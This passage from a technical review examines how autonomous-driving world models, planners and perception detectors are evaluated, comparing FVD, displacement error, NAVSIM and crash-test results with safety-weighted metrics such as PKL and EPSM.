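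They compare the result to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. A standard remedy is to replay varied material during training. They made the replay model by fine-tuning Stable Video Diffusion on equal numbers of driving clips and clips of activities such as cooking and sports. This model kept the original's 30% at red lights and most of its recall.

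This only weakly supports their explanation. The replay model's FVD was barely better than the original's, so it may have forgotten less because fine-tuning changed it less. Vista also trained on about 1,700 hours of video, far more than nuScenes contains. A cleaner test would fine-tune the same model on the same driving clips with and without the replayed material.

The study is also limited to one published driving model on one dataset, over 2.5 seconds. It withholds the steering and speed instructions that Vista can accept. A planner would normally specify whether the car was going to stop, so the red-light result shows what Vista predicts without that information.

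Vista also did better on one measurement of how well people were drawn. In the last frame, the outlined area of a person differed from the real one by an average of 250 pixels with Vista and 294 with Stable Video Diffusion, whose objects tended to blur and collapse. However, road users disappeared slightly more often from Vista's videos.

### Crashes that never happen

A much larger failure appears when the recording ends in a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), by a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, traces it to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that came through. Crashes are rare in driving datasets, and the people who record the data usually brake or swerve in time. When two cars in a recording are on a collision course, someone nearly always avoids the collision in the next few seconds, so a model learns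 what follows danger almost entirely from cases that ended safely.

The team took 100 dashcam recordings in which the car carrying the camera was in an accident. They started each model at four points, about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the impact. The model received one frame and the camera car's recorded path, but no information about how anyone else would move. The team labelled each generated video as a collision or not, without seeing which model had produced it.

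When started half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM, another driving world model, in 12%. The team's own model, trained partly on accident videos, generated one in 86%. Vista and GEM generated more collisions when started closer to impact, but their rates stayed low at all four starting points.

The half-second result is the most informative because the team chose only scenes that ended in a collision. Suppose that two seconds before impact, nine out of ten such situations would still end safely. A perfect model would then generate a collision in only 10% of the scenes, even though all 100 recordings ended in one. Half a second before impact, this is a much weaker explanation for missing collisions, because a car travelling at 50 km/h is only 7 metres from the point of collision and hardly anyone can still avoid it.

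The team sorted the missing collisions at half a second into four kinds:

- The camera car leaves the path the model was given, for example by stopping. This was the most common kind for both Vista and GEM.
- The gap between the two road users stops closing because they move at the same speed, or the video freezes or degrades.
- The other road user changes speed or direction in time.
- The other road user fades from view.

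In nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models, either the camera car left its path or a gap stopped closing, so vanishing objects are only part of the problem. A camera car that leaves its path is especially misleading for a planner. If the planner uses the model to predict what happens when the car holds its speed, and the model shows the car braking to a stop, the planner will count that stop in favor of holding speed, even though the real car would not stop.

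Some of these false escapes would also pass a careful plausibility check. The review *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the faults of generated scenes into five classes: poor visual quality, inconsistency over time, violations of traffic rules, violations of physics, and failure to follow the given conditions. It notes that FVD can't give detailed information about each class. A van that fades away is inconsistent over time, and a camera car that leaves its path fails to follow the given conditions. But in one of the Wisconsin scenes, GEM generated a video in which the car in front accelerated away, so the rear-end collision didn't happen. Such a video can be sharp, consistent, legal and physically possible but still wrong about what was going to happen.

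Baraldi and colleagues also had AI models grade generated driving scenes from 1 to 4. Vista got 1.9 for obeying traffic rules, the lowest score of the five video models graded on this, and no video model averaged 3 or higher across all criteria. These grades are rough evidence because the video models generated clips of different lengths from different inputs, and Baraldi and colleagues consider human judgment more reliable.

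### Training on accidents

The Wisconsin team calls its model a "neutral world model", meaning it should favour neither safe nor dangerous endings. Like Vista, it starts from Stable Video Diffusion. The team fine-tuned it on 7,700 clips from nuScenes and 7,939 from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 show a crash and the rest show the uneventful driving beforehand. After the team repeated clips of turns to balance the manoeuvres, 41% of the training examples showed crashes.

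A model trained on so many crashes might generate them even in routine driving. To check, the team tested the models on 50 uneventful clips from MM-AU, which resemble the accident footage, and 100 from nuScenes. The neutral model generated a false collision in 8% of the MM-AU clips, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On nuScenes, no model exceeded 1%. The neutral model's FVD on routine driving was similar to or better than that of Vista and GEM, so comparing FVD on these clips would not have shown how differently the models handle an imminent crash.

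False alarms at these rates could still be a serious problem for a car. The 8% comes from four clips out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. Suppose one in every 1,000 moments of driving were half a second from a crash, which is far more than in reality. For every real collision it correctly predicted, the model would generate about ten false ones at a false collision rate of 1%, and more than 90 at a rate of 8%.

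The crash test may also make the neutral model look better than it is. Each generated clip lasts about four seconds, and the neutral model receives the camera car's position at four moments in the clip. When a clip starts half a second before impact, all four moments come after the impact. A path that ends abruptly suggests that the car hit something, and a model trained on thousands of crashes could learn to use that clue. The team smooths the recorded paths, which weakens the clue but may not remove it.

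### Extra weight for road users

The team also changed the training loss. The model learns to generate video by removing noise from a compressed version of a real clip. If $z$ is the compressed clip and $\hat z$ is the model's attempt to recover it, the bounding-box-guided loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(s)\sum_{t,c,i,j} W_{t,c,i,j}\,\big(\hat z_{t,c,i,j}-z_{t,c,i,j}\big)^2\Big], \qquad W_{t,c,i,j} = 1 + q_t\,\bar A_{t,c,i,j}$$

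Here $t$ is the frame, $i$ and $j$ give the position in the compressed image, and $c$ is the channel, one of four numbers stored at each position. The factor $\lambda(s)$ depends only on how much noise was added. The program calculates the extra weight $\bar A$ in three steps:

1. Make a mask video that marks the boxes around road users and leaves everything else blank.
2. Compress the mask video and a completely blank video with the same encoder, and square the difference between them at each position.
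3. Rescale each channel so that the squares of its values add up to 1 over the whole clip.

The switch $q_t$ is 1 if the model receives the boxes for frame $t$ as an input, and 0 if it does not.

Every position keeps a weight of at least 1, so hazards outside the boxes count as much as they did before.

The extra weight is small, however. If a pedestrian's box covers 10 positions in each of 25 frames and the mask affects all 250 equally, each position gets an extra weight of $1/\sqrt{250}$. An error there then counts only 6% more than one elsewhere. The ball term that Lu and colleagues added for Pong could make an error count about 100 times as much.

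The extra weight also applies only to frames for which the model receives the road users' positions. In the crash test, the model had to infer those positions, so the accident videos probably account for most of the difference between the neutral model and the others. The team compared versions with and without the box weights, but on a different task, in which generated road users had to follow prescribed boxes. The weights improved accuracy on that task, especially for pedestrians.

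### Choosing between two paths

The Wisconsin team then tested whether the neutral model helps a car choose what to do. The model generated one future for each of two possible paths. A program detected road users in the generated frames, estimated how close they came, and scored each path for safety, progress and comfort. The path with the higher score was selected.

The first test used 200 scenes in which only one of two driving policies proposed a path that succeeded under the scoring rules of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. The paths chosen with Vista averaged 0.637 out of 1, and those chosen with the neutral model averaged 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have averaged 0.959. Since every failed path scored below 0.2, choosing at random would have averaged between 0.48 and 0.58, so Vista was only slightly better than chance.

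For the second test, the team drove a van at low speed towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart while someone pulled the cart across the van's path. They ran six trials and picked ten frames from each, five before the dummy started crossing and five while the driver was braking for it. At each frame, the program had to choose whether to drive on or brake. The team counted the driver's action as correct.

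| World model | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| Neutral world model | 90% | 100% |

In one of Vista's videos, the dummy stayed at about the same distance even though the van was supposed to be driving towards it. The neutral model's three mistakes were all decisions to brake in the last frame before the dummy moved.

This test also partly addresses the concern about clues in the recorded path. During the crossing, the path for driving on was hypothetical and contained no sign of an impact, yet the neutral model still showed the danger. But the 60 frames come from only six approaches, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent results. The program also never controlled the van. The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate each clip, which is much too slow for a moving car. Because it generates only one future for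 each path, it would usually miss a crash that had a 10% chance of happening.

### What FVD leaves out

Recent benchmarks measure individual road users and physical motion as well as the look of whole videos. One of the 24 measures in *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) is how confidently a classifier recognises each vehicle and pedestrian cut out of the generated frames. DiST-4D had the best FVD, 58, but scored only 51% for pedestrians on this measure, while DreamForge scored 77% despite a much worse FVD of 190.

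Even this object-level score can hide poor results for pedestrians. Judging from the combined scores, vehicles count for about 90% of the total and pedestrians for 10%. As a result, OpenDWM has the best combined score, 36.3 against DreamForge's 32.0, although it scores only 57% for pedestrians. The classifier also checks only whether a pedestrian looks right, not whether they are walking into the road.

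A car's own motion can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. If a generated car brakes harder than its tyres allow on a wet road, a planner may wrongly predict that it can stop in time. To measure such errors, *VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,080 combinations of vehicle, speed, manoeuvre, road grip, scene and lighting. It then compared the car's motion, estimated from each generated video, with the simulator's record. Of 12 models, DrivingWorld came first for motion but ninth for visual quality, with an FVD of 507.

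DrivingWorld had an advantage over the general video models because the driving models received the car's path, while the general models received only a first frame and a caption. GEM and Epona, both driving models, make a fairer comparison. Their FVDs were almost identical, at 599.8 and 599.4, but GEM ranked fourth for motion and Epona eleventh. Epona's car stayed within the limits of its tyres' grip in 39% of the frames tested, compared with 55% for GEM and 90% for the simulator's own videos. The benchmark doesn't test how the car interacts with other traffic.

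In *ReactDrive*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do look at other traffic. Their driving model first predicts how nearby road users will respond to the car and then generates video to match. They measure how far the generated road users stray from their recorded paths and how often a collision appears likely. When they removed the part that predicts responses, the share of likely collisions rose from 0.26% to 0.45%. FVD worsened only slightly, from 7.30 to 7.42, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which applies the same formula to single images, improved slightly, from 23.64 to 23.47.

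*ReactDrive* treats a lower collision rate as better, which is risky given the Wisconsin results. The collision test changes the car's path, so no recording shows whether a collision should have followed. A model that turned every crash into a near miss would score a perfect 0%. The Wisconsin team avoided this problem by using recordings with known outcomes and counting both the real crashes that a model missed and the false ones that it added.

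## Does a small trajectory error mean a car drives safely?

A small trajectory error is weak evidence that a car drives safely. Many driving systems output a planned path instead of images, and researchers score that path by its distance from the one a human driver took. This score has the same main fault as pixel-level prediction error, because a half-metre error counts the same on an empty road as beside a cyclist.

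### Two plans with the same error

The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE). If $y_t$ is the car's recorded position at time step $t$, $\hat y_t$ is the planned position, and the plan has $T$ points,

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t - y_t\rVert$$

Suppose a driver overtakes a cyclist on the driver's right, leaving a gap of 0.9 metres. Two plans for the same manoeuvre each have six points, half a second apart. The first stays 0.5 metres to the left of the driver's path throughout, so its average displacement error (ADE) is 0.5 metres and it passes the cyclist with a gap of 1.4 metres. The second starts on the driver's path and drifts to the right, with errors of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 metres. Its ADE is also 0.5 metres, but it hits the cyclist at the last point.

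A third plan slows by 1 metre per second every second and stays behind the cyclist. Its ADE is 1.9 metres, nearly four times the ADE of the plan that causes the crash.

Displacement error can also miss differences in comfort. Yang, Wang and colleagues note in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that two plans can have similar errors even when one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason.

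### Planning without cameras

UniAD and VAD, two influential driving networks from 2023, plan a car's path using images from cameras all around it. Both did well on nuScenes, where researchers compared their planned paths with the recorded driving. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of this success depended on seeing the road. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that received no camera images, only the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

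The table shows averages over plans of one, two and three seconds. These versions of UniAD and VAD also received the car's own motion.

| Planner | Displacement error | Collisions with road users | Kerb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

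Ego-MLP had the lowest displacement error and about the same collision rate as the other two networks. Li and colleagues then replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. VAD's displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, while its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, a small absolute change but a relative increase of nearly two-thirds.

A small trajectory error doesn't necessarily mean a car drives safely, partly because about 74% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where a car can usually continue as before. The collision rate also adds little information. The human driver didn't crash, so a plan that stays close enough to the human's path won't crash in the recording, whether or not the planner detected other road users.

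Li and colleagues added the kerb measure because the other two scores barely penalised plans that ran off the road. The new measure sometimes reversed the ranking of planners. When they also trained their own simple planner to recognise the road layout, its displacement error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but its kerb collision rate fell from 4.26% to 2.60%.

Reducing one kind of collision can also increase another. UniAD has an optional post-processing step that moves the planned path away from other road users. This step lowered its collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised its kerb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

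### Better forecasts and worse driving

Ego-MLP showed that a planner could score well without looking at the road, but it didn't show how such a planner would drive. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The open-loop score depends on errors in position and heading over eight seconds. The closed-loop score comes from letting the planner drive for 15 seconds, and depends on factors including collisions, progress and comfort. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

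| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 42 | 93 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 38 | 76 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.89, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 exactly the reverse. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score although it used only the centre line of its route and the car's recent motion, with no information about other road users.

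Small errors matter more in closed loop because they change where the next plan starts. In one example, PDM-Open's errors began to compound after half a second, and the car eventually left the road. In open-loop evaluation, the next plan would have started from the human driver's position again.

Dauner and colleagues also made a hybrid planner, which used PDM-Closed's path for the first two seconds and a learned correction after that. The simulated car used only the first two seconds of each plan before receiving a new one, so the correction didn't change how it drove. The closed-loop score stayed at 93, while the open-loop score rose from 42 to 84.

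*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a paper on the nuPlan benchmark, warns that simulated traffic follows rules similar to IDM's, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. That probably doesn't explain the result, because IDM scored about the same in such traffic (77) as in the table above (76), where other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

### UniAD and VAD in crash tests

The nuPlan test gave planners the exact positions of other road users. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) instead tested UniAD and VAD with camera images in dangerous scenarios. It edited 14 nuScenes sequences with a neural renderer, a network that learns a scene from recorded images and can draw it from new positions. Each test placed a vehicle where the car would hit it in about four seconds unless the car braked or steered. Each scenario ran 100 times with small variations.

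| Planner | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Crossing vehicle | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| UniAD with post-processing | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| VAD with post-processing | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Simple braking rule | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |

On the original recordings of the same 14 sequences, the displacement error two seconds ahead was only 0.75 metres for UniAD and 0.71 for VAD. Their open-loop collision rates were at most 0.21%.

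UniAD usually detected the vehicle it was about to hit. It detected stationary vehicles 5 to 15 metres away 97% of the time, so a detection score alone would not have revealed the problem either. The simple braking rule in the table used UniAD's own detections and avoided most stationary vehicles. But braking could not prevent the head-on collisions, because the other vehicle kept moving towards the car.

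These rates don't estimate how often UniAD or VAD would crash on ordinary roads, because Ljungbergh and colleagues chose situations that would end in a crash if the car did nothing. They also left out pedestrians, whom their renderer could not draw properly, and the other vehicle never reacted.

They scored each run with a simple harm function, turned around so that higher is better. A run without a collision gets 5 points, and any other run gets

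$$4\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{v_i}{v_r}\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ is the impact speed if the car had done nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points. This score is more relevant to safety than displacement error, but Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025), in *VaViM and VaVAM*, accidentally found a way to cheat it. One of their faulty models scored above 4 because it left the road and never met the other vehicle.

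### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM, a benchmark that replaces displacement error with simulated outcomes, penalises leaving the road as well as hitting someone. As *NAVSIM* (2024) describes it, a planner receives real sensor data and commits to a path for four seconds. A program simulates the car following that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

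$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

Each part runs from 0 to 1:

- **NC (no at-fault collision)** is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- **DAC (drivable area compliance)** is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- **EP (ego progress)** is the car's progress divided by an estimate of how far it could safely have gone.
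- **TTC (time to collision)** is 0 if the time to collision falls below a threshold and 1 otherwise.
- **C (comfort)** compares acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, with fixed limits.

A zero in either NC or DAC makes the whole score zero. The other three terms are weighted, and a high score on one can offset a low score on another. In the cyclist example, the plan that drifts right would score 0. If the driver was doing 30 km/h and could not safely have gone faster, the plan that slows down would cover 76% of the possible distance in four seconds and score 0.90, assuming full marks on the other terms.

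NAVSIM also removes easy scenes. Continuing at the same speed and heading scored 79% on the original data, compared with 91% for human drivers. On the remaining scenes, continuing this way scored 22%, and human drivers scored 95%.

But the gates apply to single scenes, and the final score is an average over all scenes. A planner that causes a crash in 2% of scenes and is perfect in the rest scores 98%, while one that never crashes but makes only 90% of the possible progress scores about 96%. A gate also gives a light touch the same zero as a fatal collision.

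### Does the NAVSIM score predict closed-loop driving?

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a Bosch study, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes. They calculated the rank correlation between each NAVSIM measure and the Bench2Drive driving score. For displacement error, they used a separate set of seven systems.

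With $n$ systems and a correlation of $\rho$, a standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}\rho \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

| Open-loop measure | Systems | Correlation with driving score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 | 0.30 to 0.97 |
| No collision | 8 | 0.45 | −0.37 to 0.88 |
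| Displacement error | 7 | −0.14 | −0.81 to 0.68 |

The paper reports −0.36 for displacement error, but the values in its table give −0.14. A negative value is desirable here because lower error is better. The interval is so wide that the relationship could be strong or absent. Only three systems appear in both sets, and the two sets use different versions of the driving score, so the study can't firmly establish that NAVSIM predicts driving better than displacement error does. It also can't establish that progress is a better predictor than avoiding collisions.

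The driving score doesn't measure safety in any case. For each route, it multiplies the percentage completed by a penalty for every infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, the same as one that drives half the route without an infraction and stops. One version of the score also multiplies by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly.

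This matters for the most surprising result, which is that a system called SafeDrive had the best no-collision score but only the fifth-best driving score of the eight. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. But they also write that the version of the driving score used for these eight systems relaxes the time limit and that slowness is reported separately, so their explanation is doubtful. Without SafeDrive, the correlation for no collision rises from 0.45 to 0.67.

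The no-collision scores were also close together, from 97.8% to 99.5%, which leaves little room to rank the systems. Small differences in this score can still matter for safety. If every lost point came from a collision with a road user, SafeDrive would cause such collisions in 0.5% of scenes and UniAD in 2.2%, more than four times as often. A better test would compare the no-collision score with the number of collisions in closed loop.

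Wang, Jiang and colleagues also propose a simpler score, the product of NC, DAC and EP, which gives the same correlation of 0.90. This score should be calculated for each scene and then averaged. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the NAVSIM formula to average results. For example, putting UniAD's averages into the formula gives about 79, but its actual score is 83.4.

### High NAVSIM scores and failed turns

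*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that driving models that plan turns well often fail to complete them in closed loop. It tested models on 269 turns in three simulators built from real recordings. Four of the models scored between 88.6 and 91.7 on the second version of NAVSIM, where human drivers scored 94.5. On NAVSIM's own turns, 86% to 95% of these models' plans succeeded. In closed loop, the same models completed only 9% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the test was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed on 88% to 100% of turns.

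The cars typically failed by leaving the road, hitting something beside it, missing the turn or stalling. Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles.

Small errors in heading explain many of the failed turns. Gao and colleagues repeated turns that three models had completed, but rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. Rotating it towards each model's vulnerable side made the models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs. After 5 metres, a heading error of 4 degrees puts a car only about 0.35 metres off its path, which is roughly Ego-MLP's displacement error on nuScenes.

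They also rotated the plans on failed turns to correct the car's heading error. This rescued 36 of 71 turns, while rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction rescued 3.

### When open-loop error does track failures

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of one design in many sizes on about 447,000 hours of human driving. The models predicted the movements of several road users at once and were trained to minimize the log loss of those predictions. As training compute increased, log loss and displacement error both fell. When the researchers adapted the models to drive a car in 30-second simulations, the number of failures fell along a similar curve.

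Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a mismatch because they compared models that differed in design, size and training objective. This fits the results of Babaeizadeh and colleagues, who also compared different sizes of the same model. So a team that only makes its planner larger and trains it on more data has some reason to trust open-loop loss to track progress.

This is only partial evidence about crashes, though, because a simulation counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The measure therefore partly rewards imitation, as the training loss does, and the published curve doesn't show collisions separately.

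*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports collisions separately. In closed loop, its planners hit fewer vehicles and left the road less often as they trained on more scenes. For planners that imitated human driving, the improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

Bartoccioni and colleagues found the opposite when they put nine versions of one driving model, differing in size and amount of training data, through NeuroNCAP's head-on crash tests. The table shows four of the versions, with displacement error measured on the closest of five sampled paths.

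| Parameters | Training examples | Displacement error on nuScenes | Head-on collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206 million | 38,000 | 1.14 m | 44.4% |
| 206 million | 139,000 | 1.00 m | 50.0% |
| 356 million | 139,000 | 0.85 m | 70.0% |
| 1.35 billion | 139,000 | 0.80 m | 56.8% |

Across all nine versions, the rank correlation between displacement error and collision rate is −0.88, so versions that predicted the human's path more accurately usually crashed more often. Bartoccioni and colleagues think the larger and better-trained versions learned to follow the expected path more rigidly, even when another vehicle was coming towards them. The training recordings contained no such hazards. Waymo's simulations used a varied selection of recorded situations instead of staged crashes, which may be why better imitation helped there.

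## Do safety-weighted detection scores predict crashes better than ordinary ones?

Some safety-weighted detection scores predict simulated crashes slightly better than ordinary ones. But the evidence comes from two small studies, and no one has tested most of the proposed scores this way. The scores are used to evaluate detectors, which are networks that report the objects around a car as boxes with a position, size, heading and speed. Researchers have tried safety-weighted metrics in driving perception for longer than in any other field.

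### Average precision and the nuScenes Detection Score

A detector gives each box a confidence value, and developers discard boxes below some threshold. Precision is the share of the remaining boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that have a matching box. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

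Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, count a box as a match if its centre is close enough to the object's centre, seen from above. They calculate AP for ten classes of object at four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres). If $\mathrm{AP}_{j,r}$ is the result for class $j$ at a limit of $r$ metres, the mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of all 40 results:

$$\mathrm{mAP} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\big(\mathrm{AP}_{j,0.5}+\mathrm{AP}_{j,1}+\mathrm{AP}_{j,2}+\mathrm{AP}_{j,4}\big)$$

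Older benchmarks require the predicted box to overlap the real one. This penalizes pedestrian detections, because a small box that is slightly misplaced may not overlap the real one at all.

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines mAP with five average errors $e_k$, which measure position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing:

$$\mathrm{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\mathrm{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,e_k)\big)\Big]$$

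The five errors cover only boxes that match an object, so a missed object affects NDS only through mAP.

Suppose the dashcam car is travelling at 50 km/h. One detector misses a parked car 50 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side. Another misses a 40-year-old pedestrian crossing the dashcam car's lane 20 metres ahead. If each class contains 10,000 objects, either miss lowers its class's AP by about 0.0001, mAP by 0.00001 and NDS by 0.000005. The nuScenes validation set has roughly 122,000 objects in range, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), so no single miss can visibly change the score.

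NDS gives more weight to misses in rarer classes, however harmless the missed object. One miss in a class of 1,000 objects lowers the score ten times as much as one in a class of 10,000. NDS also ignores the direction of a position error. Placing a pedestrian a metre too far away lowers the score as much as placing one a metre too near, although only the first error makes the car brake late.

### Comparing a planner's output

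One way to find out which errors matter is to see whether they change a planner's output. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories. Given a map and the objects from the last two seconds, it outputs a probability for each position the car might occupy over the next four seconds. Their score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), runs this planner once on the true objects and once on the detected ones:

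$$\mathrm{PKL}(A)=\sum_{0<\Delta\le T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*_{\le t})\,\Big\|\,p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid A(s_{\le t}))\Big)$$

Here $o^*$ stands for the true objects, $A(s)$ for what detector $A$ finds in the sensor data $s$, and $x_{t+\Delta}$ for the car's position $\Delta$ seconds ahead. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Take one future moment, and suppose that a planner that knows about the crossing pedestrian gives a 90% probability to the car having stopped short. Without the pedestrian, it gives 20%. The miss then adds

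$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx 1.15$$

to PKL. If missing the parked car changes the probability of stopping only from 20% to 21%, it adds 0.0003.

However, PKL measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm the change does. In this example, if the detector falsely detects a pedestrian on an empty road, the two distributions swap places and the penalty for the needless stop is 1.36, which is higher than the penalty for running someone over.

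Philion and colleagues showed that PKL gets worse when a detector misses closer or faster vehicles, while NDS hardly changes. They also asked people online which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous, choosing pairs on which PKL and NDS disagreed. People agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This supports PKL as a measure of what looks dangerous, but the responses cover only 75 scenes with artificial errors. Some participants' comments, such as one that the car "runs into an object", also suggest that they had misunderstood the task.

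### Weighting objects by danger

Criticality scores don't need a planner. They use quantities such as speed, distance and likely injury to calculate how much each object matters. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe one that dates from 2020:

1. Predict where the car and every real object will go over slightly more than the car's braking time.
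2. Mark a missed object as critical if it will come closer than a safe distance.
3. Estimate the impact speed, and assign a factor of 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for a risk of serious injury, or 0 for probable death.
4. Multiply the frame's ordinary detection score by the lowest factor.

Missing the parked car leaves the factor at 1 because the car is not in the way, while missing the pedestrian lowers it to 0.5 or 0. In an example from Volk and colleagues, a detector found five of nine objects and reported no false ones, so its precision was 100%. Its safety score was 0 because it missed a cyclist on a collision course.

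Safety weighting can change which detector ranks best. On a simulated motorway, the detector RRC had the lowest mAP of three (0.04) but the highest safety score (0.19). The detector with the highest mAP (0.21) had a safety score of 0.14. Volk and colleagues conclude that RRC found fewer objects but more of the relevant ones. They did not test whether a car using RRC would crash less.

*EPSM*, by Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), replaces the fixed steps with smooth formulas. It also scores lane detection, but the part for objects starts with a criticality between 0 and 1, based on the time to collision in seconds:

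$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{3(\mathrm{TTC}-2.5)}}$$

The car would reach the crossing pedestrian in 1.4 seconds, which gives a criticality of 0.96. Pedestrians within about 5.6 metres automatically get a score of 1, but the paper gives no separate rule for those farther away, so this example uses the general formula.

The severity $I$ comes from a model fitted to real accidents. For a pedestrian of age $A$ hit at $V$ km/h, the probability of death or serious injury is

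$$P = \frac{e^{z}}{1+e^{z}},\qquad z=-2.9893+0.0013V^2+0.0286A$$

At 50 km/h and age 40, this is 80%, which EPSM converts to a severity of 0.64. Each missed object gets a weight $w = C \times I$. With the worst miss first, the object score is

$$S_{\mathrm{obj}} = 1-\frac{16w_0+4w_1+\sum_{i\ge2}w_i}{16c_0+4c_1+\sum_{i\ge2}c_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the criticality of object $i$, and detected objects have a weight of zero.

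If the pedestrian is the only object, a detector that misses them scores 0.36, which is "very bad" on EPSM's scale. If the detector also finds the parked car, the score rises to 0.49, which the scale labels "low probability of minor injuries", although EPSM's own injury model gives an 80% chance of death or serious injury. EPSM gives the worst miss extra weight, which reduces the averaging problem but doesn't remove it.

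The parked car has such a large effect because EPSM bases criticality on the larger of a time term and a distance term, and the distance term depends on how close two objects will pass. Anything that passes within 3.5 metres gets a criticality of at least 0.95, however far ahead it is, so a row of correctly detected parked cars can reduce the effect of a missed pedestrian on the score.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 simulated accidents with artificial detectors. In one accident, the detector missed a car approaching from the left. As the car came closer, EPSM's object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while an ordinary score combining precision and recall stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. This shows that the formula reacts to danger as intended, but not that EPSM predicts crashes, because no car acted on the detections.

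Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use physical units instead of a score from 0 to 1. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake. If the object is stationary along the car's path, the car's speed is $v$, the distance is $R$ and the reaction time is $t_r$, the required deceleration is

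$$a=\frac{v^2}{2(R-v\,t_r)}$$

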